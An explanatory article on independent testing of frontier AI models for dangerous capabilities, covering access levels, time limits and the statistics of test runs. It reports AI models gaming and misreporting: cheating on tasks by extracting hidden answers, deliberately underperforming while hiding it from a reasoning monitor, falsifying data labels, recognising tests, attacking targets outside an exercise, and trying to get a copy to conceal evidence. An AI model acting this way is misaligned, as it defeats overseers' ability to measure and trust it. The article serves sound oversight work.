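# Independent external evaluation of frontier AI models: who should test for dangerous capabilities, and with what access

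## What it means for an outsider to test a frontier model

Independent external evaluation is the testing of an AI model by people its developer neither employs nor controls. The developer is the company that trains and releases the model, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Developers of the most capable models already test for dangerous abilities before release and publish much of what they find in a document called a system card. Outside testers check some of that work and add other tests. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about who the outside testers should be, how much they should see, and whether a company may turn them away.

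A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of general benchmarks, so an unchanged model can lose that status as others improve.

A dangerous capability is an ability that could contribute to severe harm. The usual areas of concern are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and acting without human control. Many of these abilities also have good uses. A model that finds software flaws can help an engineer repair them or an attacker exploit them, so testers ask how much the ability would add to what a malicious person could already do.

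### One test, from harm scenario to release

In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, examined the hacking skills of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced on 7 April. The institute published the results as *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026).

A test of this kind starts from a harm scenario. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) describes mapping specific pathways to harm (who the attacker is, what obstacles they face now, and what a model could supply) and designing tests around them. If the concern is a beginner attacker, the prompts should read like a beginner's. One scenario for Mythos Preview was an intruder who already has access to part of a company's network and wants control of all of it.

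Testers cannot let a model attack a real company, so they need tasks that stand in for the harm. UK AISI used two kinds. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model must find a "flag" hidden in a target computer system, and a program can check whether it succeeded. "The Last Ones" is a much longer task that simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. UK AISI estimates that it would take a human about 20 hours. The institute describes its practice networks as small and undefended, so taking one over does not show that a model could beat a company whose security staff are watching.

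Testers next try to draw out the most a model can do, which is called elicitation. They rewrite prompts, give the model tools and software for retrying, train it further on similar problems, or get round the safeguards that make it refuse. According to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*, UK AISI explicitly directed the model to attack and gave it network access. Testers who do too little elicitation understate the danger, because a criminal group with months to spare may find tricks that a tester with two weeks did not. UK AISI admitted in 2024 that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to get the most out of a model that a determined attacker would. Testers overstate the danger when they tune their prompts on the same tasks they later score, so the institute keeps the two sets of tasks separate.

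Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of the expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The average matters as well as the number of completed runs, because a model that always stalls at step 30 is much closer to being dangerous than one that always stalls at step 3. With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. A newer checkpoint (a saved version of the model) later finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, and finished a second simulation, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. A score therefore applies to a particular version of a model, which the product's name alone does not identify.

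A model that cheats can make its test score unreliable. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit evaluator, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and tried to estimate its time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. The model cheated repeatedly, on one task by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with an upper limit of 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these estimates robust.

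Interpreting a score requires a capability threshold, which is a level of ability, set in advance, that should trigger some action by the developer. METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy, but its own measurement was not enough to settle the question, so it had to rely on benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and on the general trend of progress. Thresholds are often described in words rather than numbers, so applying them involves judgement even when the measurements are good. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 uses two such thresholds for biology and chemistry. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. Anthropic placed the model above the first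 and below the second, "with some uncertainty".

The last stage is the release decision. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the general public and supplied it to organisations that defend important software. UK AISI's score did not determine that choice, since OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 differently even though it also finished The Last Ones three times in ten. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) also records the sceptics' point that the two models were level on a range of cyber benchmarks.

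### Capability and safeguards

Suppose a user with some laboratory training asks a model how to make a known biological weapon, and the model declines. The refusal does not show whether the model could have given a correct answer. Safeguards are the refusal training, filters and monitoring that aim to stop misuse of a capability the model has, but they do not remove the capability.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that share one underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations working in those fields can apply for Mythos. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), also from Anthropic, describes one such safeguard in an earlier version, which gave Fable 5 users answers from a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, on some topics. A tester who put hacking problems to Fable 5 through the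 public service would have spent much of the time grading Opus 4.8, and would have badly underrated Fable 5.

Capability and safeguards therefore need different tests. To measure capability, the tester wants the filters off and a helpful-only model, a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. To check whether the safeguards work, the tester needs the product that users will get. UK AISI asks developers for both.

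A developer can accept that a model has a dangerous capability and still release it, arguing that safeguards will contain the danger. Anthropic did this with Fable 5.1, which has the CB-1 capabilities described above. The argument depends on the safeguards, which a cleverly built prompt (a "jailbreak") may defeat and which might not work if someone steals the model. Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, but how reassuring that is depends on how hard people had looked for one.

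### Evaluation, red teaming, audit, certification and approval

Brundage and colleagues define evaluation broadly, as any activity that measures or characterises an AI system or the organisation that operates it. This definition includes UK AISI's hacking test, red teaming and uplift studies. In red teaming, experts probe a model much as an adversary would. This gives a deeper view than a fixed set of questions, but it takes many human hours, and UK AISI notes that its experts usually try each scenario only once. An uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without the model.

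In an audit, the auditor checks a company's claims and practices against a standard. This may include testing a model, but it may also cover how the company guards its models from theft, how it uses them internally and who can halt a release.

Certification is a formal statement that something meets a published standard. Anthropic holds a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI governance, but it covers the company's management system, not any particular model. In 2024, UK AISI considered the science "too nascent" for an independent evaluation to certify a model as safe.

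A product that needs approval can't go on sale until a body with the power to refuse has approved it. METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol was not an approval. OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned the public not to treat the test as robust formal oversight.

Some arrangements are harder to classify as external testing. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) summarises a trial in which Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Anthropic hired the participants through the contracting firms SepalAI and Mercor, and the accountancy firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The results informed the release of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's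 *System card* (2025) records that the company could not rule out that the model gave enough help to require "ASL-3", a stricter tier of protection in its own policy, and that it released the model under that tier.

The trial was an internal evaluation, even though outsiders did much of the work, because Anthropic set the question and judged what the answer meant for release. Deloitte's marking guards against wishful grading, but a marker cannot object that the scenario was the wrong one. Payment does not determine whether an evaluation is external. A paid outsider who chooses the tests and draws the conclusions is still an external evaluator, though the fee raises a question about independence. The interpretability company Goodfire is harder to classify. It will study the inside of OpenAI's models and publish some findings, but its assessments are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz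 (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked a lot like contract work.

### Who the evaluators are, and how they got here

External evaluators come in several kinds:

- Government institutes, chiefly UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), bring national-security expertise that private testers mostly lack.
- Nonprofits such as METR specialise in testing, and METR takes no payment from developers for it.
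- Commercial firms such as Accenture evaluate models alongside other business.
- Open researchers, including academics and independent security specialists, test whatever the public can use, often without any agreement with the developer.

Outside testing of frontier models is less than four years old. In March 2023 the group that became METR, then part of the Alignment Research Center, published an account of its tests of GPT-4 and Claude. UK AISI began building its team that November and was soon testing models before release. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen model reports up to September 2026, twelve of them in partnership with developers and three on Chinese models with no company involvement. Insurance Journal (2026) reported in May that CAISI had expanded its testing agreements with the industry. For most of this period, according to Apollo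 Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), outsiders often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. That began to change in early 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In September company leaders promised to take in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access close to an employee's. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team such access. OpenAI followed in November with a pilot involving four organisations, which NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found much more restrictive than the promise.

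Arguments about outside testing often confuse who does the testing with what the tester gets to see. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported that in September 2026 Anthropic left UK AISI out of its pre-release testing for the first time. METR did test the model, Mythos 5.1. The difference was in who got to test it, not in the quality of access.

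The same tester can also have different access from one evaluation to the next. For Claude Opus 5.5, later that September, METR (2026) ran its capability tests over ten business days through the interface software developers use, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary. Six weeks later, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on a far deeper examination of the company. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

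## The case for outside testing and the objections to it

The argument for outside testing runs as follows:

1. Some frontier models may enable severe harm to people who had no part in buying or selling them.
2. Public information does not show which models these are.
3. The developer gains from releasing a model and bears only part of any harm.
4. An outsider with adequate access would find errors or omissions in the developer's assessment, at acceptable cost.
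5. So outsiders should test frontier models before major decisions about them, such as a public release.

The argument for outside testing is that even honest developers make mistakes, have reasons to interpret the evidence in their own favor, and keep some of it private.

### Premise 1: some models may enable severe harm

A company that buys access to a frontier model accepts some risk in return for what the model can do, but the victims of an attack planned with the model's help never agreed to that risk. Developers themselves treat such an attack as a real possibility, as Anthropic did when it judged that Fable 5.1 had CB-1 capabilities.

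Sceptics answer that such judgements rest on tests that predict real harm poorly. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, point out that commonly used benchmarks with fixed questions have validity problems, meaning that a score may not measure what it is supposed to. Gasser et al. (2026), in *AI's Measurement Trap*, add the problem of Goodhart's law, in which people start to optimise for the measure and lose sight of its aim. Some tests are also becoming too easy. According to the news site The Decoder, METR considers its time-horizon estimates unstable above 16 hours, and Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to pass that mark.

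Poor tests can err in either direction, though, because undefended practice networks make a model look too dangerous and weak elicitation makes it look too safe. The premise is only that some models *may* enable severe harm, so uncertainty about the tests doesn't refute it. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that demanding very strong evidence before acting can lead governments to systematically neglect some risks, and that industries such as tobacco and fossil fuels have used calls for "evidence-based policy" to delay regulation.

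The objection also applies to the developer's own tests, which it uses to help decide whether to sell a model. If those tests are weak, that is a reason to improve them and have someone else review them.

### Premise 2: public information does not show which models are dangerous

Developers already publish a lot. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August, devotes about sixty pages to misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend). That section lists its limitations, including that models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes. Anyone can also test the product on sale, so it is fair to ask what an outsider with special access would add.

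One answer is that the company chooses what to publish. Brundage and colleagues note that public documents rarely give the precise conditions of an evaluation or enough detail to tell whether the company softened or withheld bad results.

The products on sale may also not be the company's strongest models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives an example from the debate over whether AI is speeding up its own development. Someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models can argue that capabilities jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise grew at the usual pace. Once the internal models are included, that account no longer fits, and the estimated speed-up rises from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the earlier rate.

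### Premise 3: the developer bears only part of the harm

One objection to outside testing is that liability and reputation already give developers every reason to be careful, so outside testers add little. A company whose model contributed to a massacre would face lawsuits and lose customers, and might not survive.

A company can't lose more than it has, so liability may not deter it from risking larger harms. Suppose a release would earn a developer $1 billion but has a 1% chance of causing $200 billion of harm. The expected harm is $2 billion, so society loses on average unless customers gain at least another $1 billion from the release. If the developer has only $50 billion to lose, its own expected loss is $500 million, and it still gains on average. These figures are invented, but a company's expected loss is smaller than the expected harm whenever the possible harm exceeds its assets.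 Liability is weaker still if victims can't prove in court that the harm wouldn't have happened without the model.

Insurers could fill part of the gap, since whoever pays for a disaster has a reason to inspect the risk beforehand. But some insurers have asked governments about excluding AI risks from their policies, and Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide those requests quickly, whether or not they allow the exclusions.

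Reputation depends on what customers and the press can find out. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) observe in the *Yale Journal of Law & Technology* that the firms that make and sell AI are also key players in designing its evaluations, which also serve as marketing. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims still rest entirely on tests that companies run themselves or on assessors they select. Developers' conflicts of interest are a reason to have someone else check their work, but outside evaluators can have conflicts too, so this doesn't show that any particular outsider is fit to do it.

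### Premise 4: outsiders would find errors at acceptable cost

The developer built the model, employs the people who understand it best, and holds all the records, so an outsider who arrives for two weeks may know too little to correct the developer.

This is partly true. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the preparations for gpt-oss, a model whose weights (the numbers that make it work) anyone can download and alter. OpenAI wanted to know whether a malicious user could train the model further until it reached a dangerous level of capability in biology or hacking. The test required large training experiments, which few outsiders have the equipment to run, so OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its methods and results over several weeks instead of repeating the work. It changed the final procedure in response to some of their recommendations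 and published its reasons for rejecting the rest. By OpenAI's account, then, outsiders improved an experiment they could not run themselves, though it does not say whether the changes altered the result.

METR found plainer mistakes in a risk report that Anthropic wrote in February 2026. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a survey about how people used Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) criticised the survey's sample size and questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR judged that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion, but other evidence, including METR's own tests, led it to agree that the risk was very low.

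The most important case is METR's review of the August report on how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic meets the threshold in its safety policy when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI could plausibly be the cause. It therefore matters a good deal whether the speed-up is clearly below twofold or right at that threshold.

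Anthropic's public report put the speed-up from AI at "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, which METR read. The private version's central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also called it "plausible" that its overall speed-up did exceed two. Using the private figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

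METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public report had understated the acceleration, mainly by omitting the uncertainty around an estimate of 1.97, which is only just below 2. Anthropic's staff already had the figures, so the review corrected the public's understanding more than the company's. This is the best reply to the claim that the developer knows best, because a developer may know something and still not tell the public.

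METR's estimate was still imprecise with more access. In the assessment it published alongside the review, METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's combined benchmark index were rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analytical choices gave values from 1.1 to 2.9.

The work took little staff time. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts it at about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, with around fifteen interviews, or roughly half a year of one person's time, plus whatever time Anthropic's own staff gave up. The risks to secrecy and security and the potential for delay are harder to quantify, and developers object to those more than to the expense.

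Developers sometimes correct themselves, too. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that Anthropic disclosed the missing filters in the August report and downgraded its February verdict. The disclosure counts in favour of self-checking, but the lapse had lasted eleven months.

### Why the second tester needs different methods

A second test is less useful if it misses the same dangerous models as the first. Suppose a developer's test misses 30 of 100 dangerous models, and an outsider's test also misses 30% of dangerous models. If the two tests' errors are unrelated, the outsider's test catches 21 of the 30 that the developer missed, leaving 9. If both tests miss exactly the same models, the outsider's test catches none of the 30.

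The joint miss rate is the first test's miss rate multiplied by the share of its missed models that the second test also misses. If each test misses 30%, the joint rate is 9% when their errors are unrelated (0.3 × 0.3), 15% when the second test misses half of what the first one missed (0.3 × 0.5), and 30% when their errors are identical (0.3 × 1). An outsider who deliberately looks where the developer's test is weak could bring the joint rate below 9%.

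A second tester should therefore use different methods. Rerunning the developer's benchmark with the developer's prompts can catch arithmetic errors, but will probably miss the same dangerous models that the developer missed. A new harm scenario, different elicitation or another kind of evidence, such as staff interviews, gives a better chance of catching them. Some failures may still affect every method, because a model that recognises tests may behave well in all of them.

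Extra tests also produce extra false alarms. If two tests each wrongly flag 10% of safe models, their errors are independent, and either flag is enough to stop a release, then 19% of safe models will be held back. Developers can fairly object if nobody takes these wrongly delayed releases into account.

### Premise 5: from the premises to testing before major decisions

A critic can accept everything so far and still object that a clean result gives false assurance. Using the same figures, suppose 100 of every 1,000 models are dangerous and there are no false alarms. One test that misses 30% of dangerous models passes 930 models, of which 30 are dangerous, or 3.2%. Two such tests with unrelated errors pass 909 models, of which 9 are dangerous, or 1%. If both tests miss the same models, the figure stays at 3.2%, but a public that assumes the tests are separate checks will believe it is 1%.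 If a company loosened its safeguards because of that belief, people could be worse off than if nobody had run the second test.

A test that finds no danger may also miss problems that arise before or after it. Apollo Research argues that tests of a model's final version could not have caught recent incidents such as the one involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, because the problems arose much earlier in development. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes the model or the software around it.

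These are good reasons to distrust a bare "pass", but weaker reasons to do without outsiders, because the developer will issue its own reassurances either way. Manheim, in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, describes both trusting evaluations and ignoring them as mistakes. Evaluators can make the mistake of trusting them less likely by stating exactly what their work covered. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) do this at the top of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call their review "relatively lightweight", say that they worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and disclose that the company could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

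Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises a related objection to the promises of deep access that company leaders made in September 2026, asking how to ensure that the results will be useful. An evaluator with access can gather evidence, but may still lack a good question or a sound method, and may not be free to share the results. For example, according to Brinsa, METR saw scores for unreleased models during its autumn work at Anthropic but neither requested nor received access to the models themselves. METR said that after Anthropic's redactions, readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". They got an informed opinion, which is worth having, but little of the evidence behind it. So the "adequate access" in premise 4 has to include enough freedom to publish.

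The argument also needs a premise missing from the numbered list, that someone will act on what the testers find. Torchbearer Community, a campaign group's newsletter, summarises its co-founder Gabriel Alfour's view that even perfectly trustworthy warnings matter only if somebody has to respond to them. Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, tried to measure the response. It collected 1,120 findings from 449 outside evaluations and identified 179 that met its criteria for significant risk. For 154 of those (86%), it found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented. The true rate of neglect is probably lower, because companies may have fixed some problems quietly or without crediting the outsider. The paper traced some effect on government policy for only 40 of 211 findings, one of which involved binding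 action.

Timing also limits the response. METR's warning about Anthropic's July models appeared in November, too late to inform any decision the company made about them in the summer.

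## Levels of access to a model, to information and to time

Two evaluators with "pre-release access" to a model can learn very different things about it if one has three days to send it prompts and the other has a month to retrain it and compare notes with the developer. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes access along three dimensions: what a tester can do with the model, what the developer tells the tester about it, and how long the tester has. The paper is based on public information, so some private arrangements may allow more access than it records.

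### Access to the model

Some outside testers get no access before release and can test only the product on sale. UK AISI had no pre-release access to Claude Mythos 5.1, which caused concern at the institute and in the British government, according to *Financial Times* sources cited in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). The product's filters can hide what the model can do, request limits can leave too few results for reliable statistics, and any danger the testers find is already on the market.

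With **black-box access**, a tester can send inputs and read outputs before release. Charnock and colleagues also count some valuable additions as black-box access: a helpful-only version of the model, the option to switch filters off, and the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering).

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows why a helpful-only version matters. One test had 60 multiple-choice questions on the practical know-how needed to create a biological threat. Astra scored 63%, below the expert baseline of 80%. But it had declined to answer many of the questions fully, and counting all of those as correct raised its score to 90%, so the test didn't establish whether Astra could match the experts. A helpful-only version, which would answer every question, would narrow the range of possible scores.

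The chain of thought helps a tester tell whether a model that failed a task was unable to do it or held back. It can also reveal evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41% of samples at a high effort setting and 51% at the maximum. Apollo compared these rates with GPT-5.5's because it had never had access to the chain of thought of GPT-5.6 Sol, a more recent model.

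Written reasoning is not a reliable record, though. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide this. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's.

**Grey-box access** adds a partial view of the model's internals and some power to change it. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives every possible next token a probability. A black-box tester sees only the token the model picked. A tester who can see the probabilities can calculate how likely a particular dangerous answer is without waiting for the model to produce it. If the answer is 20 tokens long and each token has a probability of 0.7, the whole answer has a probability of 0.7²⁰, or about 1 in 1,250. A black-box tester would need thousands of runs to find that answer reliably.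 But the calculation covers only one wording, and the model may be able to give the same information in many others.

Grey-box access can also include fine-tuning, which means training the model further on data the tester chooses. Fine-tuning may reveal abilities that prompting misses, and it imitates an attacker who can retrain the model. It is therefore most useful for models that users can fine-tune themselves, either because the developer sells fine-tuning as a service or because the weights are public.

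**White-box access** lets a tester inspect and alter everything inside the model. The tester can change the model's activations, the internal values it computes while producing an answer, and see whether a hidden ability appears. Gradients show how a small change in the input or the weights would affect the output, so the tester can calculate which changes would push the model towards a forbidden answer instead of guessing. The tester can also examine the safety filters separately from the model. The tester doesn't need a copy of the weights for any of this, because the developer can keep the model on its own servers and provide access through an interface.

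In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access to a closed model. OpenAI's November arrangement with the interpretability company Goodfire comes closer to this. Deeper access creates more ways for secrets to leak. The British security think tank RUSI (2026) consulted 39 experts to map those risks by type of access.

### Information from the developer

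A tester who knows nothing about how a model was built has to guess where to look. Charnock and colleagues list four kinds of non-public information that help testers, and for each they distinguish minimal, substantial and comprehensive disclosure.

- **Training data.** At a minimum, the developer names the topics it excluded and the dual-use topics it kept. It can go on to estimate how much hazardous material got past its filters, or let the tester search the data. If the developer removed certain virology papers, the tester can check whether the model learned the same material elsewhere.
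- **Deployment settings.** These include the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before a user's first message), the tools the model can use, and the software that lets it work as an agent. Without them, a tester may mistake an instruction to avoid a topic for ignorance of it.
- **Internal results.** The least a developer can offer is a yes-or-no statement, such as OpenAI's assurance to METR in 2025 that METR's findings did not contradict its own. Sample sizes and methods allow the tester to judge the developer's tests, and full transcripts allow the tester to check them.
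- **Safeguards.** A list of protections tells the tester what exists. Error rates and filter thresholds show where the protections might fail, and the developer's own collection of successful attacks gives the tester a head start in defeating them.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received answers to a questionnaire and an account of incidents inside OpenAI, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected this conduct and shared it. METR could not have learned as much by running software tasks, because the evidence came from OpenAI staff's use of the model.

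### Time

Providers can use the EU's 2025 Code of Practice to show that they meet the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, available from the Future of Life Institute, calls for enough time to design or adapt tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. It gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, uses the same figure for substantially new systems.

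Evaluators have usually had much less. Most of the figures below come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* by miclchen, who used an AI model to compile them from public documents and then spot-checked the results.

| Model | Release | Evaluator | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI and Apollo Research | Less than a week |
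| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | CAISI | 1 week |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |

Many developers don't disclose these times, so the table may not be typical of the industry. Still, Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) also reports that the longest continuous access was no more than three weeks for a model that nine outside groups tested. METR first received a version of GPT-5 four weeks before launch. That would be 20 business days if its access lasted until release, but miclchen could not establish whether it did.

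Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop. Apollo did report on Astra after three days of access, with the visible chain of thought available for only two of them. It warned that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way, because its access was short and the rate of evaluation awareness was high.

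A longer test also has drawbacks. Company staff have to support it, it may delay the release, and the developer may change the model so much in the meantime that the results no longer apply to the version it sells.

### What a limited number of runs can show

A short test also limits how many times the evaluator can run the model, and rare behaviour is easy to miss. Suppose a model does something harmful in a fraction *p* of its runs. Each run has a probability of 1 − *p* of being harmless, so the probability that *n* independent runs are all harmless is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is therefore

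1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Apollo's work on Astra shows why the number of test runs matters. In a simulated research task, GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs, while Astra did so in 17 of 10,000, or 0.17%. If Apollo had run Astra only 100 times, it would have had a 16% chance of seeing at least one falsification (1 − 0.9983¹⁰⁰). With 1,000 runs, the chance would have been 82%.

The same formula gives a 95% upper bound on the true rate after a clean result. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true rate were any higher, a test of that size would come out clean less than 5% of the time.

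If a model shows no misbehavior in 300 test runs, the upper bound on its rate of misbehavior is 1%. At that rate, it would misbehave 10,000 times in a million uses, so 300 clean runs are weak reassurance about a popular product. Lowering the bound to ten in a million would take 300,000 clean runs.

That many runs may be possible with short questions, but not with long tasks. UK AISI gave Claude Mythos Preview ten attempts at The Last Ones, its simulated network attack. Had all ten failed, the true success rate could still have been as high as 26%. (The exact formula is needed here, since 3/*n* is accurate only for larger samples.)

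The bound also applies only to the conditions of the test. Apollo ran Astra another 20,000 times with prompts that explained how inaccurate data would cause harm, and saw no false labels. That gives an upper bound of 0.015%, yet without the explanation the same model had falsified labels at more than eleven times that rate. UK AISI found a similar effect in simulated hacking exercises. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. More runs with the stricter instructions would have estimated the lower rate more precisely, but would not have revealed the higher one.

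The calculation also assumes that the tester recognises every harmful run. If the grading software catches only half of them, the upper bound doubles, so 300 apparently clean runs rule out only rates above 2%. If the model behaves better when a run looks like a test, no number of clean runs gives an upper bound on the rate of harmful runs in ordinary use.

### Three combined levels

Charnock and colleagues combine the three dimensions into access levels, which they intend as a common vocabulary for developers, evaluators and governments.

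**AL1** is black-box access with limited information. It includes the helpful-only version, the chain of thought and the ability to switch filters off. The paper suggests it could suit a minor update or a model that poses little risk.

**AL2** adds fine-tuning, output probabilities, the safety filters' responses and a detailed description of the developer's own tests. It is meant for models with a significant jump in capability. Charnock and colleagues consider it clearly feasible, because it is unlikely to pose significant security risks and existing technical and legal safeguards can probably handle the remaining risks.

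**AL3** is white-box access with comprehensive information, including full internal reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data. It may suit a model with a very large jump in capability, especially if the release decision depends on the results.

The paper matches these levels to three standards in the EU Code: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. The Code does not define the levels, and the paper acknowledges that others may read the Code differently.

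The levels distinguish model access better than they distinguish time. Charnock and colleagues describe AL1 as leaving too little time to design new tests, but their specification sets the same minimum for AL1 and AL2, 20 business days. None of the evaluations in the table above clearly met that minimum, so none clearly reached even AL1, however good their access was otherwise. A developer that announces "AL2 access" should therefore also say how many days the evaluator had.

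More of one kind of access can sometimes make up for less of another. Output probabilities give a more precise estimate from fewer runs, which helps when time is short. But an evaluator with three days can't read thousands of pages of internal results, and some problems are very hard to find without access to the model's internals, however much the developer discloses. A backdoor, for example, is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, which a black-box tester would have to guess.

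These levels apply to tests of a model. An audit of a company also needs governance records, staff interviews and information about how the company allocates its computing power. For audits, Brundage and colleagues propose a separate scale of AI Assurance Levels, from AAL-1 to AAL-4, which measures how much confidence the conclusions deserve. An auditor at AAL-1 relies heavily on what the company provides, while an auditor at AAL-4 can rule out significant deception. Brundage and colleagues say AAL-4 is not yet feasible.

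### Which version, and at what stage

An evaluator may test the final version of a model, an earlier checkpoint from its training, or a model that the company already uses internally. The final version is the most relevant to the public, but the developer may have already announced a launch date by then and have little time to respond to worrying results.

Earlier checkpoints give more warning, and some have not yet learned to refuse. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, gave a virology test to one pre-release OpenAI checkpoint, which refused no questions and outscored every human expert who had taken the test. An evaluator who has several checkpoints can also see when an ability appeared. But later training can raise or lower the scores, so someone has to repeat the important tests on the version that goes on sale.

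The EU Code provides for lighter tests throughout development, at points that the developer sets by time, computing power used or stage of training. These tests need not meet the Code's full standards for evaluations, which include the provisions on outside evaluators. The Code also provides for outsiders to have free access, after release, to the most capable version on the market and to the one with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similar to or safer than one already judged safe.

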